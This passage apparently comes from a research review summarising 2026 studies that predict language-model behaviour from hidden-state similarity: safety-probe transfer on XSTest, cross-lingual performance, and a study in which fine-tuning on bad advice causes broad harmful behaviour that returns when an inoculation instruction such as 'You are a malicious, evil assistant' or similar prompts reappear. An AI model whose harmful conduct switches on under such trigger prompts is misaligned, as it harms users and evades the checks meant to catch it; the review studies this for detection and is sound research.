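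A probe that detected only alarming words would also transfer to a successor given the same prompts. XSTest partly guards against this by including such words in harmless prompts. The base-model probes scored 0.878 to 0.931 on XSTest, well above the best text-only classifier's 0.728. On the separate set, their lead shrank to between 0.03 and 0.20, and they flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful. Tsatsos also gave every model plain text, so the results don't show whether the probes would work when a chat template surrounds the prompt.

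### Predicting performance from similarity

In their comparison of pooling rules, Al Ali and colleagues (August 2026) also measured how well similarity to English predicts performance. The best score correlated with topic classification performance at 0.68 in the chat version of Gemma 3 and 0.97 in the chat version of Ministral 3. For reading comprehension, the best correlations ranged from 0.70 to 0.97.

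For translation, Al Ali and colleagues held the target language fixed and measured quality by overlap with a reference translation. The best correlation between quality and the source language's similarity to English ranged from 0.63 to 0.88. For the source language's similarity to the target language, the best correlation ranged from 0.43 to 0.81 and was lower in five of six models. In a second analysis across all language pairs, the best weighted combination of similarities put at most 12% of the weight on similarity between source and target. They take this as evidence that the models translate through English internally. For seven pairs of closely related languages, source-target similarity got 84% to 88% of the weight, though that result rests on only 14 translation directions.

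These correlations help predict where a model will do badly, but they don't establish why. Even a similarity score lowered only by token counts or punctuation could predict performance if the languages it affected also had little training data. A fairer test would control for the amount of training data and the number of tokens, then check whether similarity still improves the prediction. Al Ali and colleagues also note that the correlations may be inflated because the classification and reading tests use the same kind of text as the similarity scores.

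### Predicting behaviour from the final token

*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues, November 2026) compared prompts within one model. Training a model on bad advice in one field can make it behave badly in others. *Inoculation prompting* reduces this by adding an instruction such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to every training example and leaving it out afterwards. In Qwen2.5-7B, this reduced the share of harmful answers to 1.2% without a system prompt, but the share rose to 48.1% when the instruction was restored. Some other prompts also brought the behaviour back.

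To predict which prompts would do so, Kwon and colleagues read the final prompt token before the model began its answer. They computed its cosine with the average final-token vector from the training examples, using different questions from those on which they measured behaviour. Across 18 system prompts, they compared this cosine with the similarity of the prompts' text to the original instruction. They repeated the test on a model trained to write in capitals, with 20 prompts. The figures are rank correlations with how often the behaviour returned:

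| Behaviour | Model | Final-token similarity | Text similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Harmful answers | Qwen2.5-14B | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Capital letters | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.90 | −0.24 |
| Capital letters | Qwen2.5-14B | 0.92 | −0.19 |

Text similarity probably failed for capitals because "Do not write in uppercase" resembles the original instruction but means the opposite. The final-token vector can separate the two because it reflects what the model is about to write. The best layers for capitals were 27 and 47, close to the output, where the vector may already largely determine whether the first word is in capitals. The probability of a capitalised first word would be a stronger baseline.

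Kwon and colleagues report running the layer search on a held-out set of prompts, so it is less of a concern than usual. But each set of test prompts includes the original instruction, which is likely to rank near the top on both measures and so strengthen the correlation. The shared chat template can raise all the cosines without changing their order, so a high cosine alone wouldn't identify a dangerous prompt.

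Kwon and colleagues describe their results as correlational. Patching could test for a causal link. Researchers would replace the final-token vector of a harmless prompt with that of a prompt that brings the behaviour back, then check whether harmful answers return. A vector from an unrelated prompt, such as one asking for legal advice, should not have this effect.
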